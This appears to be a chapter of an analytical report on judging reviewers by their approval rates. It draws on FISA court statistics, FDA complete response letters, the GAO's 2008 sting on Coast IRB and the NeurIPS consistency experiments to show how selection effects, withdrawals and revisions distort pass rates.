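If a large number of possible requests have chances of approval spread evenly from 0 to 1, the pass rate is halfway between *c*/*B* and 1. When the cost is a tenth of the benefit, submitters drop every request with less than a one-in-ten chance. The remaining requests have an average chance of 55 per cent, so the pass rate is 55 per cent. When the cost is nine-tenths of the benefit, the pass rate is 95 per cent.

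The cost of making a request could explain the surveillance court's 99.97 per cent approval rate only if it were about 99.9 per cent of the warrant's value to the government. A few weeks of work by lawyers and analysts would not plausibly cost that much.

Clarke would also count the embarrassment of being refused. If a refusal does damage *L*, the threshold rises to (*c* + *L*)/(*B* + *L*), but *L* must be very large to explain a pass rate near 100 per cent. Suppose the paperwork costs 1 per cent of the benefit and a refusal hurts as much as an approval helps. The threshold is then about one-half and the pass rate about 75 per cent. To reach 99.97 per cent, a refusal would have to hurt roughly 1,500 times as much as an approval helps.

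So if requests take little effort and offer large rewards, the court should regularly refuse some of them, as long as their chances of approval are spread out. But if the government knows almost for certain how the court will rule, those chances are all close to zero or one. Even a trivial amount of effort is then enough to deter weak requests, because nobody bothers to file one that is sure to fail. Clarke's argument therefore depends much more on the government's ability to predict rulings than on the effort a request takes.

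Clarke points out in a footnote that a merely good request, with perhaps an 80 per cent chance of success, would still be worth making, and that many such requests would lower the approval rate. He suggests that the judges' preliminary views prevent this, because the government learns from a judge's doubts either how to fix the request or that it will fail.

Recent figures fit this explanation. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance that the government filed in 2025. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* gives a second count, required by a 2015 law, which also includes physical searches. It starts from proposed applications, the drafts that the government must submit at least seven days before it wants a ruling. On this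 count, the court received 257 proposals in 2025, refused 3 in full and 15 in part, and approved the rest, many with modifications. The government then filed 254 final applications, three fewer than it had proposed.

Three full refusals in 257 is a rate of about 1.2 per cent, some 36 times the rate in the court's first decades. If one request in a hundred was unsound, the minimum share of unsound requests that the judges missed is about 97 per cent on the older record and zero on the 2025 count of proposals. An evaluator who calculates this minimum from final applications may blame the judges for missing requests that they had turned away earlier.

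The change in counting also makes one well-known comparison misleading. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court had refused 26 applications in full and 50 in part in 2017, a record, after refusing 21 in its previous four decades or so. But the 2017 figures included proposed applications, which the older totals left out, so nobody can tell from these numbers whether the court had become stricter, or by how much.

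The government sometimes wrongly predicts how the court will rule. Under Section 702, a US surveillance law, the court reviews certifications that authorise categories of surveillance of foreigners abroad. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reports that the court issued a denial order on 20 February 2025, before approving a new certification on counternarcotics on 9 April. Thousands of routine warrant requests are probably a poor guide to how the court will treat a new kind of surveillance.

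The same reasoning applies to ethics reviewers. A review costs very little compared with the value of the drug trial it allows, so cost alone can't explain Coast IRB's unbroken run of approvals. The company could have attributed the approvals to very clear rules or to discussions with researchers before the vote. But it would have needed records of those discussions, because poor reviewing could also produce an unbroken run of approvals.

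### Keeping out hopeless cases

Cost also determines how reliable a reviewer must be to deter people who know their case is unsound. They win approval with probability *m*, the miss rate, so applying is worthwhile for them if *m* is greater than *c*/*B*. A reviewer can deter them only by keeping the miss rate below that ratio. For new drugs, *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) puts the ratio at around 15 per cent for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes last before approval.

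*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how crossing the threshold can have a large effect. A trial costs 1 unit and approval pays 100, so the ratio of cost to payoff is 1 per cent. One company in a hundred has a promising drug with an 80 per cent chance of working, and the other 99 know that theirs are useless.

If the regulator's miss rate is just under 1 per cent, only the promising companies run trials. On the example's assumptions about how well a trial separates good drugs from bad, the regulator approves about 7.6 per cent of their drugs, and about 3 per cent of the approved drugs don't work. If the miss rate reaches 1 per cent, the other 99 companies run trials too. The pass rate drops to about 1.1 per cent, and about 93 per cent of the approved drugs don't work. A slightly more lenient regulator can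 therefore have a much lower pass rate, so a low pass rate doesn't prove rigour.

Bates and colleagues then apply the condition to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assuming that the final trials cost $50 million. If the agency requires two successful trials, an ineffective drug has a 0.0625 per cent chance of approval. A company that ran the trials for such a drug would lose $44 million on average if approval were worth $10 billion, but gain $13 million if it were worth $100 billion. If the agency requires only one trial, the chance of wrongful approval is 0.5 per cent and the company breaks even at $10 billion. Bates and colleagues leave out the agency's other checks and the penalties that a company might face, so the real incentive to seek approval for an ineffective drug is smaller. The result is still uncomfortable, because a fixed standard deters hopeless cases least when the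 reward for approval is greatest.

This reasoning can count in a reviewer's favour. If applying takes little money or effort, approval is valuable, and people with unsound cases still stay away, they must expect a refusal, which is evidence that the miss rate is low. But as Tetenov notes, a regulator cannot see the people it deters. A reviewer's files will therefore look similar whether it has deterred every unsound case or never attracted any.

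### A model of drug approval

Submitters often don't know whether their own case is sound, and can gather evidence before deciding whether to apply. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), model this situation as a game between a firm and a regulator. "Endogenous" here means that the regulator's agenda depends on what firms expect it to do. The game runs as follows:

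1. The firm learns privately whether its product is of a stronger or a weaker type. The regulator knows only how common each type is, and neither side knows the product's true quality.
2. The firm can run up to two experiments. Each costs money, and the regulator sees whether it succeeds.
3. At any stage the firm can pay to submit the product or can withdraw it.
4. If the firm submits, the regulator approves or refuses. The regulator's standard is higher than the firm's, because a mediocre drug can still be profitable.

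A product of the stronger type meets the regulator's standard after one success, while the weaker type needs two. Neither type is worth submitting with no successes, and the regulator approves both types with two. Submissions with one success and one failure are the difficult ones, because the regulator wants to approve the stronger type and refuse the weaker one but can't tell them apart.

When weaker products are common, the regulator approves only some of the submissions with this mixed record. If it approved them all, every firm with a weaker product would submit, and the average quality would fall below the standard. The regulator therefore sets the approval rate so that a firm with a weaker product gains nothing on average by submitting.

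To see the effect of the submission cost, suppose that the standard is 0.35 and that, after one success and one failure, the stronger type has an expected quality of 0.375 and the weaker type 0.25. In the model, quality is also what the firm earns from approval. If submitting costs 0.05, the regulator approves one mixed record in five, because a one-in-five chance of earning 0.25 is worth exactly 0.05. If submitting costs 0.10, the regulator approves two in five. In both cases, firms submit four stronger products for every weaker one, because that mix has an average quality of exactly 0.35.

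| | Submission costs 0.05 | Submission costs 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger products among submissions | 80% | 80% |
| Pass rate | 20% | 40% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 40% |
| False refusal rate | 80% | 60% |
| Submissions ending in a wrongful approval | 4% | 8% |

Doubling the cost doubles both the pass rate and the wrongful approvals. If the approval rate stayed the same, a higher cost would drive out more of the weaker products, so a firm's willingness to pay makes its submission more credible. The regulator responds by approving more often, which attracts weaker products again until the mix is what it was before. The public gets more good drugs and more bad ones. An evaluator who saw the pass rate rise after fees rose might conclude that the higher fee had improved the pool, although in this example the pool had not changed.

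Carpenter and Ting tested parts of the model on American drug approvals. Their data show how much selection happens before the regulator decides. Of 16,723 drugs that had reached human testing and had reliable records, firms eventually submitted 2,789, or 16.7 per cent. Firms had abandoned the others or left their status unresolved. Some of those decisions must have been commercial, so the figure doesn't show that five in six drugs were unsafe or ineffective.

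Wrongful approvals are hard to observe, so Carpenter and Ting used indirect measures. For 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they counted the lines that a government report devoted to significant label changes after approval, which half of the drugs had. For 1,071 drugs approved since 1984, they checked whether each drug had later left the market in at least one other highly developed country (6.1 per cent had) and whether it had failed to enter five or more such markets (2.9 per cent had).

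They assumed that experiments cost less for firms that had already taken many drugs into trials. Their main prediction was that, among larger firms, more experience goes with more wrongful approvals when development is short and fewer when it is long. The data consistently supported the prediction for long development. Support was mixed for short development, and in the label data it was statistically significant only in a group of 18 drugs.

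The evidence on submission costs is weaker. Carpenter and Ting had no direct measure of them, so they relied on a 1992 law that charged firms fees, which the FDA used to hire reviewers and speed up its decisions. Because delay costs a firm much more than the fee, they treated the law as a reduction in the cost of submitting. If their model is right, faster approval should have led to fewer wrongful approvals, whereas many critics of the law feared more. All four of their estimates were consistent with the model's prediction, but only two were statistically significant. Both of those used a drug's failure to enter foreign markets as the measure of wrongful approval, and that failure may reflect a firm's commercial choices. Carpenter and Ting also acknowledge that better technology for detecting hazards could explain the result. The effect of submission costs is therefore a possibility that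 evaluators should keep in mind, but it is not yet established for drug regulation.

### Submitters also learn what a lax reviewer accepts

Selection removes the cases that submitters expect the reviewer to refuse. Whether it also removes the unsound ones depends on the reviewer.

Suppose there are 100 possible cases, one at each score from 1 to 100, and those above 60 are sound. A strict reviewer approves everything above 60 and a lax one approves everything above 20. Submitters know both rules and can score their own cases accurately, so they submit only cases that will pass. The strict reviewer receives 40 cases and the lax one receives 80, half of them unsound. Both approve every case they receive, so both have a pass rate of 100 per cent.

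Submitters to a lax reviewer can be just as careful as submitters to a strict one. They can truthfully say that they screen every case and never submit one that falls short. When a reviewer's defenders cite this screening, an evaluator should ask what standard the submitters used. If they were only predicting the reviewer's decision, their screening reproduces the reviewer's faults as well as its strengths.

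Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, prove a version of this point for drug trials, in a model where companies also choose how large a trial to run. An easier statistical test for approval leads makers of less effective products to apply. They also point out that a strict test can keep away makers of effective products, especially drugs that would earn little, such as those for rare diseases. Neither effect may show up in the number of refusals, because weak drugs can pass a lenient test and the good drugs that a strict test keeps away are never submitted.

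This is consistent with Clarke's conclusion that people should look at the substance of what the court approves, and that even a court that satisfied its fiercest critics might still approve everything. But it means that the court's defenders can't use the approval rate as evidence either. If a reform made the judges much stricter, the government would adjust its requests, and the rate could return to its earlier level.

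The adjustment takes time, though, and the cases decided in the meantime can be revealing. Klerman and Lee describe how Daniel Klerman used such a period to study private criminal prosecutions in the thirteenth century. Judges at first respected settlements between the parties, but later took jury verdicts anyway, which probably surprised the parties. For a while, juries decided cases that would normally never have reached them. They found the defendant guilty in 37 per cent of the settled cases, compared with 82 per cent of those the parties had chosen to fight.

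A reviewer that suddenly becomes stricter creates a similar opportunity, because for a few months it will receive cases prepared for the old standard. If refusals jump and then fall as submitters adapt, the reviewer was probably approving cases before the change that the new standard excludes. An annual pass rate could hide the jump, so the evaluator needs month-by-month decisions, starting before the change.

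## Counting withdrawals and grading revisions

Reviewers do much of their work on weak cases before the formal decision. For example, an ethics board's secretary calls a researcher to ask about a dose, the researcher lowers it, and the board approves a plan whose earlier version it would have refused. This counts the same in the pass rate as an approval that nobody had thought about. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to reconstruct each case's record from the day it opened.

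### Rebuilding the record

An analyst should list every case that submitters opened during a given period and follow each one until it ends. A list of decisions would leave out the cases that never reached one. Each case should keep the same number through all its versions. Otherwise, a plan that a researcher withdraws in March and gets approved in May, after repairs, will look like one withdrawal and one clean approval. A case opens when the reviewer's staff first read any version, even if everyone involved calls it a draft.

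Suppose an ethics board reports that it approved 196 of 200 plans, a pass rate of 98 per cent, but its files show that researchers had opened 250 cases.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Board approved the plan as first submitted | 110 |
| Board returned the plan, then approved a revised version | 74 |
| Board approved part of the plan | 12 |
| Board refused the plan | 4 |
| Researcher withdrew after the board raised a concern | 24 |
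| Researcher withdrew before the board had commented | 6 |
| Case still open | 20 |
| Total | 250 |

The board approved 110 of the 250 cases as first submitted, or 44 per cent. It would be fair to exclude the 20 open cases and the 6 that researchers withdrew before hearing from the board, which raises the share to 49 per cent of 224. In the other 114 cases, the researcher revised the plan, got only part of it approved, withdrew it or was refused.

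This affects what an evaluator can infer about the miss rate. Suppose independent experts think a fifth of plans are unsound when they first arrive. Comparing that figure with the board's 2 per cent refusal rate would suggest that the board missed at least 90 per cent of unsound plans, but this compares first versions with final ones. If all 114 interventions count as catches, the board stopped or changed about half of the plans it commented on or approved, and the minimum miss rate falls to zero. The credibility of that lower figure depends on how many of the interventions dealt with a real defect.

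Open cases also need attention, because a long delay can end a project that has a deadline without any refusal. A delay may also mean only that the reviewer is short of staff. Annual statistics are a poor record of delay. In 2016 the government asked the surveillance court to certify surveillance programmes under Section 702, and the court did not act on the request that year. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts records the decision in a footnote to its table for 2017, so an evaluator who had only the 2016 decisions would miss the case.

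### The surveillance court's revisions

In July 2013, Senator Patrick Leahy asked the surveillance court how it handled government requests. Its presiding judge, Walton (2013), replied that its approval rate of over 99 per cent counted only final applications. The government changed many requests before that stage and dropped others, often after learning that a judge would not approve them.

In October Walton reported that 24.4 per cent of matters between July and September 2013 ended with substantive changes, either to the information the government had supplied or to the powers it received, because of something the court had asked or done. The figure excluded corrections of typing errors. Walton thought the three months were typical, but the court had only just begun to count. He also acknowledged that it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court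 alone had caused it.

Brenner (2013), in *The Data on FISA Warrants*, took this figure to mean that the court "bounces a quarter" of applications. Brenner is a former inspector general of the National Security Agency (NSA), whose surveillance the court oversees. His description is stronger than Walton's, because a request that gained one important fact counts as changed even if the judge would have approved it anyway. The law professor Stephen Vladeck, whom CIO quoted, thought the data "practically useless" unless one knew what kind of push-back the court was giving, and he doubted that the push-back was very forceful.

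Later statistics partly answer Vladeck's objection. Under the 2015 law, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes annual figures, and 2016 was the first full year. The total consists of signed final applications plus drafts that the government abandoned after learning that the court would not grant them as proposed. These drafts count as denials. The total covers requests for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both.

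| Year | Requests decided | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full | Share granted as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,485 | 1,141 | 310 | 26 | 8 | 77% |
| 2017 | 1,372 | 948 | 353 | 47 | 24 | 69% |
| 2024 | 307 | 228 | 64 | 15 | 0 | 74% |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 | 61% |

The latest available figures, for 2025, appear in the Department of Justice's April 2026 letter to Congress. The court refused very few requests outright in any of these years, but between 23 and 39 per cent were granted only with changes or not granted at all. The number of requests fell by more than four-fifths between 2016 and 2025, so the larger share of changes in 2025 might come from stricter judges, rougher drafts or a different mix of targets.

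The Department of Justice (2017), by contrast, reported 1,477 final applications for 2016, of which the court refused none and modified 112. Since 1,485 minus 8 is 1,477, all eight denials must have been of drafts that the government never filed.

The two counts can move in opposite directions. By the Department's count, the court modified 7.6 per cent of final applications in 2016 and 3.2 per cent (8 of 250) of those involving electronic surveillance in 2025. By the Administrative Office's count, the share of modified requests rose from 21 to 32 per cent over the same period. The fall in the Department's figures is more likely to mean that more changes now happen at the draft stage than that the judges have become less strict.

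When a reviewer and a submitter each keep a count, an evaluator can check one against the other. emptywheel's *Contrary to Reports, We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number* (2018), a national security blog post, does this for 2017. Subtracting the 24 denials from 1,372 requests gives 1,348, but the Department reported 1,349 final applications. According to the post, the Administrative Office counted as a partial denial one application that the Department listed as withdrawn. One case out of 1,372 hardly matters, but a similar disagreement over one withdrawal would matter a lot for a committee with 20 cases.

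Comparisons between courts depend on the same choice. emptywheel's *Confirmed* (2017) concluded that the surveillance court was less of a rubber stamp than the courts that review ordinary wiretaps. The surveillance court had denied 8 of 1,485 requests, while American courts denied 2 of 3,170 wiretap requests in 2016. But Walton had written that other federal courts also use drafts and final applications when they consider wiretaps. If the wiretap figures leave out the drafts that judges discouraged, the fair comparison is with the surveillance court's final applications, and the court denied none of those. Brenner asked how often ordinary judges modify warrant requests before granting them, and without that number nobody can say which court is stricter.

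Judges still use the revision rate to defend the court. *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* (Swift, 2026) reports that James Boasberg, a former presiding judge, said in a March 2026 talk that about 20 per cent of applications had to change before approval. That is close to the roughly 21 per cent of requests modified in both 2016 and 2024, but well below the 32 per cent for 2025.

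Boasberg illustrated the court's scrutiny with questions that judges ask, such as how the government knows that the target, rather than his wife, will use a particular computer. The government would normally answer by adding facts to its application. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts a modification only when the order that the judge signs is changed, for example to shorten the period of surveillance. The official figures therefore largely omit the push-back Boasberg described, and must understate how often the court's questions change a request. Walton's 24.4 per cent did include added information, so it isn't comparable with the later numbers.

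Some withdrawals have little to do with the judge's opinion of the request. Since 2015 the court has had to appoint an *amicus curiae*, an outside adviser, for any request that raises a novel or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. In 2017 it told the government that it was considering an appointment in three matters. The government dropped or changed all three requests, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts recorded one as a modification, one as a partial denial and one as a full denial.

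Patel and Koreh, in *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts*, count six such matters between 2017 and 2019, and think the prospect of an adviser helped discourage the government from proceeding. They note that outsiders don't know whether the government later returned with new versions. By withdrawing, the government also avoided a ruling that might have bound it later. These cases are better evidence that the government wanted to avoid outside argument than that a judge had found the requests unsound, so an evaluator should list them separately from other denials.

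### Published rejections of new drugs

Few reviewers publish their reasons for returning a case, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to. FDA's *Complete Response Letters* explains that the agency sends a company such a letter, describing the deficiencies, when it will not approve a drug application in its current form. The company may then revise the application and resubmit it. In a rebuilt record, each letter counts as a returned case, whose outcome depends on what the company does next.

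The agency published these letters in batches. The first, in July 2025, contained more than 200. *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that all of them concerned products the agency later approved, and that most were already public. A reader with only that batch would see every returned application eventually succeed. In September the FDA added 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, so none of those had succeeded. An evaluator can't calculate a success rate from either batch, because that requires every application from a given period, including those the agency approved at the first attempt.

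The September release changed the agency's practice. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, notes that the agency had usually published a letter only after approving the drug, so most letters about failed applications remained unpublished. The agency also promised to release new letters promptly. But Fierce Biotech reported that the agency suspended this policy in April 2026, after a petition from an unnamed drug company, and then posted 14 more letters in July.

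One of the 14 letters was the third rejection of a cancer treatment from Hengrui Pharma and Elevar Therapeutics. Because a product can be rejected more than once, reports should state whether a pass rate is based on products or decisions. Suppose a regulator approves nine products at the first attempt and rejects a tenth three times before approving it. It has approved all ten products, 90 per cent of them at the first attempt, but only 10 of its 13 decisions, or 77 per cent, were approvals.

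The letters can also be used to check what companies tell the public. HMP Global Learning Network (2025) cites a 2015 FDA analysis, which found that companies left 85 per cent of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy out of their public disclosures. When the agency required a new trial, companies did not mention it 40 per cent of the time. An evaluator who asks submitters why they withdrew or revised a case should expect incomplete answers and also ask the reviewer for its letters.

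### Grading revisions

A count of revisions gives a corrected date the same weight as a halved dose. To tell minor revisions from major ones, an evaluator needs the first version the reviewer's staff read, the final version, and the dated correspondence in between. Reviewers may already hold this material. Walton wrote that the surveillance court keeps the staff lawyer's analysis of each request and the judge's notes, so that a judge considering a renewal can see the earlier concerns.

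The evaluator then takes a random sample of revised cases and gives both versions of each to at least two experts who had no part in the review. The experts should not know the outcome or which version came first, so someone has to remove dates and tracked changes. They judge whether each version meets the standard and grade the most important difference between the two versions.

| Grade | What changed | Example from surveillance |
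|---|---|---|
| Risk | Who is exposed to harm, or how badly | The request no longer covers one of the targets |
| Limit | How long the activity can last, or what checks apply | The judge shortens the period or requires reports |
| Evidence | The support for the same activity | The government adds facts about who uses a computer |
| Wording | Nothing of substance | The government corrects a typing error |

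The Administrative Office's list of substantive modifications is a useful start on such a scale. It includes new or altered reporting requirements, changed descriptions of targets or places, different rules for handling private information, and shorter authorisations. But changes of the same type can vary greatly in importance. A new description of a target might spare an innocent person from surveillance or merely identify the same telephone more precisely.

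Hiding the order of the versions also allows a simple statistical test. If the revisions made no difference, experts who had to choose the safer version would pick the final one about half the time. They would pick it in 30 or more of 40 pairs by luck only about once in 900 attempts.

Someone other than the graders should then read the correspondence to establish who prompted each change, because graders who knew that the reviewer had asked for a change might rate it as more important. The possible answers are the reviewer, the submitter, a third party and "unclear", and the evaluator should report the unclear cases separately instead of dividing them among the other categories. Patel and Koreh point out that the surveillance court's public figures don't show whether a modification came from negotiations between staff, a judge's demand or an outside adviser's recommendation.

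One of the court's revisions is public in enough detail to grade. ODNI (2025), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, published the court's opinions denying the counternarcotics certification in February 2025 and later approving it. The court objected that the NSA and the CIA needed a stricter test of necessity in their rules for keeping and searching information about Americans. The government amended the rules and the court approved them. The court clearly prompted this change to a limit, but the change was narrow, since the court had found the rest of the proposal lawful.

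Graders need to check whether the first version met the standard, because a reviewer can improve a plan that was already sound. That improvement may be valuable, but it doesn't count as a catch. Suppose graders examine all 74 revised plans in the invented example and find 20 with unsound first versions that the board's requests fixed. The other 54 were either sound from the start or had a fault that the researcher found without help.

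If the 12 partial approvals and 4 refusals were also justified, the board caught 36 unsound plans, or 16 per cent of the 224. If all 24 researchers who withdrew after a concern also had unsound plans, the total rises to 60, or 27 per cent. The evaluator should report this range, which is much lower than the 51 per cent obtained by counting every intervention but far above the 2 per cent of plans that the board formally refused.

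The miss rate still depends on the plans that the board approved without changes. If 20 of those 110 plans were unsound, and there were no other misses, the board missed between 25 per cent (20 of 80) and 36 per cent (20 of 56) of the unsound plans. Grading revisions can't show how many of the 110 were unsound, because it examines only plans that somebody changed.

Many repaired cases are therefore good evidence that a reviewer can find certain kinds of defect. Having few is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may be poor, or the reviewer may be rigorous and the submitters may have dealt with every likely objection in advance, as Clarke's selection argument predicts.

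### When withdrawals and revisions mislead

Companies often abandon projects because money runs out or a competitor gets there first. A reviewer that counts every withdrawal as a success therefore takes credit for projects that ended for commercial reasons. The date of a withdrawal can help identify the cause. A withdrawal before the reviewer had commented can hardly be a response to a comment. A withdrawal soon after a serious objection is better evidence that the review mattered, though the company may have been looking for an excuse to stop. Where the reason remains unclear, the evaluator can calculate the result twice, first counting all such withdrawals as catches and then counting none, as in the example above.

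Excluding withdrawals altogether would be unfair to good reviewers, because some ethics boards have made a test applicant give up just by asking questions. The evaluator should also find out what the submitter did next. If the submitter got the same plan approved by a second board, the first board did its job, but the withdrawal didn't make anyone safer.

Submitters can exploit a reviewer's habit of cutting requests by padding their first drafts. Suppose an agency wants 90 days of surveillance and knows that the judge usually cuts a quarter. It asks for 120 days and gets 90. The record shows a substantive modification, but the agency got what it wanted. Comparing the two versions will not reveal this, so graders also have to judge the final version against the standard. They can also check cases that the reviewer did not cut. If the agency regularly receives 120 days and stops after 90, it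 probably asked for more than it needed.

Padding can also happen without intent to deceive. Submitters who know that a helpful reviewer will fix their mistakes have less reason to look for them. If the same submitters keep repeating a fault, a high revision rate may mean only that the reviewer is proofreading for them. The evaluator can check for this by counting how often a fault returns after the reviewer has pointed it out.

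Reviewers who are judged by how much they change have a reason to ask for another form or a longer explanation just to look diligent. The surveillance court began counting its changes the same summer that Congress was questioning its approval rate. The 24.4 per cent figure may still be right, but the people who decided which changes were substantive worked for the court that the figure helped to defend. Outside graders would largely solve this problem if the published result were the share of cases in which a risk or a limit changed, rather than the total number of changes.

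The hardest problem is that a reviewer who helps to repair a case becomes one of its authors. Walton described daily telephone calls between the court's lawyers and the government, and meetings up to two or three times a week. Abramson, in *FISA Court*, asked whether this closeness was rigorous oversight or made final approval more likely. Patel and Koreh take the more critical view, arguing that the court and the Department of Justice work together to produce acceptable applications and that, because the government can withdraw the others, the court rarely rules on what the law forbids.

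In the reviewer's defence, a limit agreed to by telephone protects people as well as one that follows a formal refusal, and usually sooner. Publishing the reasons for withdrawals and returned cases can also partly make up for the lack of rulings. The FDA's letters do this in detail, and the Administrative Office has made a small start by reporting the requests that the government dropped or changed when the court considered appointing an adviser.

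Even with publication, reviewers may be too lenient with work they helped to write. To test for that, the evaluator can give a sample of heavily revised cases to a second reviewer who took no part in the discussions and sees only the final versions. Tracing each concern in the first reviewer's early notes is more revealing than simply comparing these cases with ones that passed untouched, which could be unfair because the revised cases were probably weaker to begin with. If the second reviewer finds a defect that the first noted at the start, and the file contains no answer to it, the first reviewer probably stopped pressing the point while helping to finish the case.

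## Blind resubmission and planted defects

A reviewer's files contain only the defects that somebody noticed. An evaluator can estimate how many a reviewer misses by submitting a case with a known defect and seeing whether the reviewer objects. In 2008, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested three medical ethics boards this way, including Coast IRB.

### The Government Accountability Office's test

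The investigators invented a company, a researcher and a surgical gel called Adhesiabloc. Under their plan, someone other than the surgeon would pour a litre of the gel into a woman's abdomen after an operation, supposedly to help her heal. The plan did not say what made up 97.5 per cent of the gel. The investigators had no medical expertise and put the plan together from material on the internet. Kutz, who presented the results to Congress, said the gel matched several of the FDA's published examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators picked three commercial boards that asked for less initial paperwork than others, then forged the documents the boards requested, including a CV and a medical licence for the researcher.

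Coast asked for a consent form simple enough for a ten-year-old to read, then approved the plan by 7 votes to 0. Its minutes called the gel "probably very safe". The plan mentioned earlier animal tests, but Coast never asked to see the results. Coast's chair later told congressional staff that she had relied on a colleague's recommendation and had not read the whole plan, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

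Meier (2009), in *An Overseer of Trials in Medicine Draws Fire*, names the other two boards as Argus and Fox. One asked for the results of the animal tests. The other wanted the diagram on which the researcher would record incisions, and asked where and when the procedures would take place. The investigators could not answer convincingly, so they withdrew the plan from both boards. Fox's staff had thought so little of the plan that they did not pass it to their board, and Argus's board had voted unanimously to refuse it.

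A rigorous review can therefore end in a withdrawal. Fox stopped a dangerous plan, but a pass rate based on formal decisions would not reflect that. Anyone running such a test has to decide in advance what counts as catching the defect. A sensible rule is to count any refusal based on the defect and any objection about it that the submitter must resolve before approval.

None of the three boards questioned the researcher's licence or forged CV, although the licence dated from 1990 and Virginia requires doctors to renew every two years. Two of the boards did notice that the plan lacked evidence that the gel was safe, but Coast missed this too.

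Coast faced a slightly harder test. Kutz told the hearing that the investigators had given "the one IRB" a false FDA clearance number for the device, and Coast's minutes cited the clearance as a reason not to assess the risk further. Without the false number, an honest board might have been more cautious. But one of Coast's doctors had doubted the clearance and emailed colleagues that a lack of FDA approval would not change the recommendation. Evaluators seldom get such direct evidence of what a reviewer would have done had the facts been different.

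The FDA then examined the case and listed five failures in its *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009), including that Coast had not established that the risks were reasonable or minimized. It also found that the approved consent form lacked basic elements, although the form was the only thing Coast had asked the investigators to change. Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies. By the end of April it had decided to close and was moving about 300 active trials to other boards, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Coast IRB closes doors after GAO sting* (2009).

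The test is much weaker evidence about ethics boards in general. The investigators had looked for boards with light paperwork, which made them more likely to find a careless one than if they had picked at random. Even in a random sample of three, one failure would be compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. Kutz said he could not tell whether the results were isolated cases or "the tip of the iceberg". Katsnelson's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reports that the medical director of another commercial board insisted that Coast was not typical. Paul Goebel, a former FDA official, said a few boards were very careful, while others worked fast and took applicants at their word.

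### Coast's voting record

The record that Coast gave the committee contains 356 plans, all of them approved. Seven members voted on each plan, and only one of the 2,492 votes was a dissent.

Meier reported that Coast had rejected one of the 356 studies. The transcript contains no rejection, so that figure may come from the single dissenting vote. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, thought the 356 might be audits and said that some audits had overturned earlier approvals. If he was right about the audits, the 356 would not be a complete record of Coast's decisions.

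Seven people who each read a plan and made up their own minds would probably split occasionally, at least on close cases. One dissent in 2,492 votes suggests either that Coast had almost no close cases or that members usually followed whoever had read the plan most carefully. The chair's account of the Adhesiabloc vote supports the second explanation, and if that vote was typical, seven votes were little better evidence of a plan's safety than one.

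### Four ways to test a reviewer

The GAO used one of four methods available to evaluators. The methods measure different things, and only some can reveal a miss rate.

| Design | What the evaluator does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Second panel | Sends the same case to two panels that do not confer | Whether decisions are consistent |
| Resubmission | Sends a refused case back in disguise | Whether refusals follow a stable standard |
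| Planted defect | Adds a known flaw to a real or realistic case | The miss rate for that kind of flaw |
| Invented case | Makes up the submitter, the documents and the activity | The whole process, including checks on who is applying |

The best-known experiments with a second panel took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2014 its organisers had two separate committees review 170 of the 1,678 submitted papers, as described in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers in the final comparison, or 25.9 per cent. If they had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 37.5 per cent. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0 per cent of papers, against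 about 35 per cent for random choice. In both years, one committee would have rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

The committees were strikingly inconsistent, but that doesn't show which one was right. Agreement wouldn't have shown that either was right, because two careless committees can agree perfectly by approving everything.

When pass rates are high, the overall agreement rate between two boards is weak evidence of careful review. Two boards that each refuse 10 of the same 1,000 plans will agree on at least 980 of them, even if they choose their refusals at random. The evaluator should instead check how many refusals the boards share. By chance, they would share at least one only about one time in ten, so even two or three shared refusals would be good evidence that both boards were responding to something in the plans.

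Resubmission is better suited to a reviewer that rarely refuses. Suppose a board refuses 2 per cent of plans, and an evaluator resubmits 20 refused plans with new names and titles. If the board refused them for stable reasons, it should refuse most of them again. If its refusals are arbitrary, it has a 94 per cent chance of approving at least 19. But this test can't detect unsound plans that the board approved the first time.

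The FDA (2008) had warned Coast about its use of expedited review, in which the chair or another experienced member can approve low-risk research or minor changes without a full meeting. According to Meier, an unqualified person had approved a recruitment advertisement that Coast's qualified reviewers had already found unacceptable.

In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci reported resubmitting 12 published papers, under invented names and institutions, to the journals that had accepted them. Editors or reviewers recognised three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. These journals rejected about 80 per cent of all submissions, so eight out of nine is roughly what one would expect if a paper's earlier acceptance did not make a second one more likely. Prejudice against unknown authors could also explain the rejections, and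 Peters and Ceci could not rule it out because they did not also resubmit papers under prestigious names.

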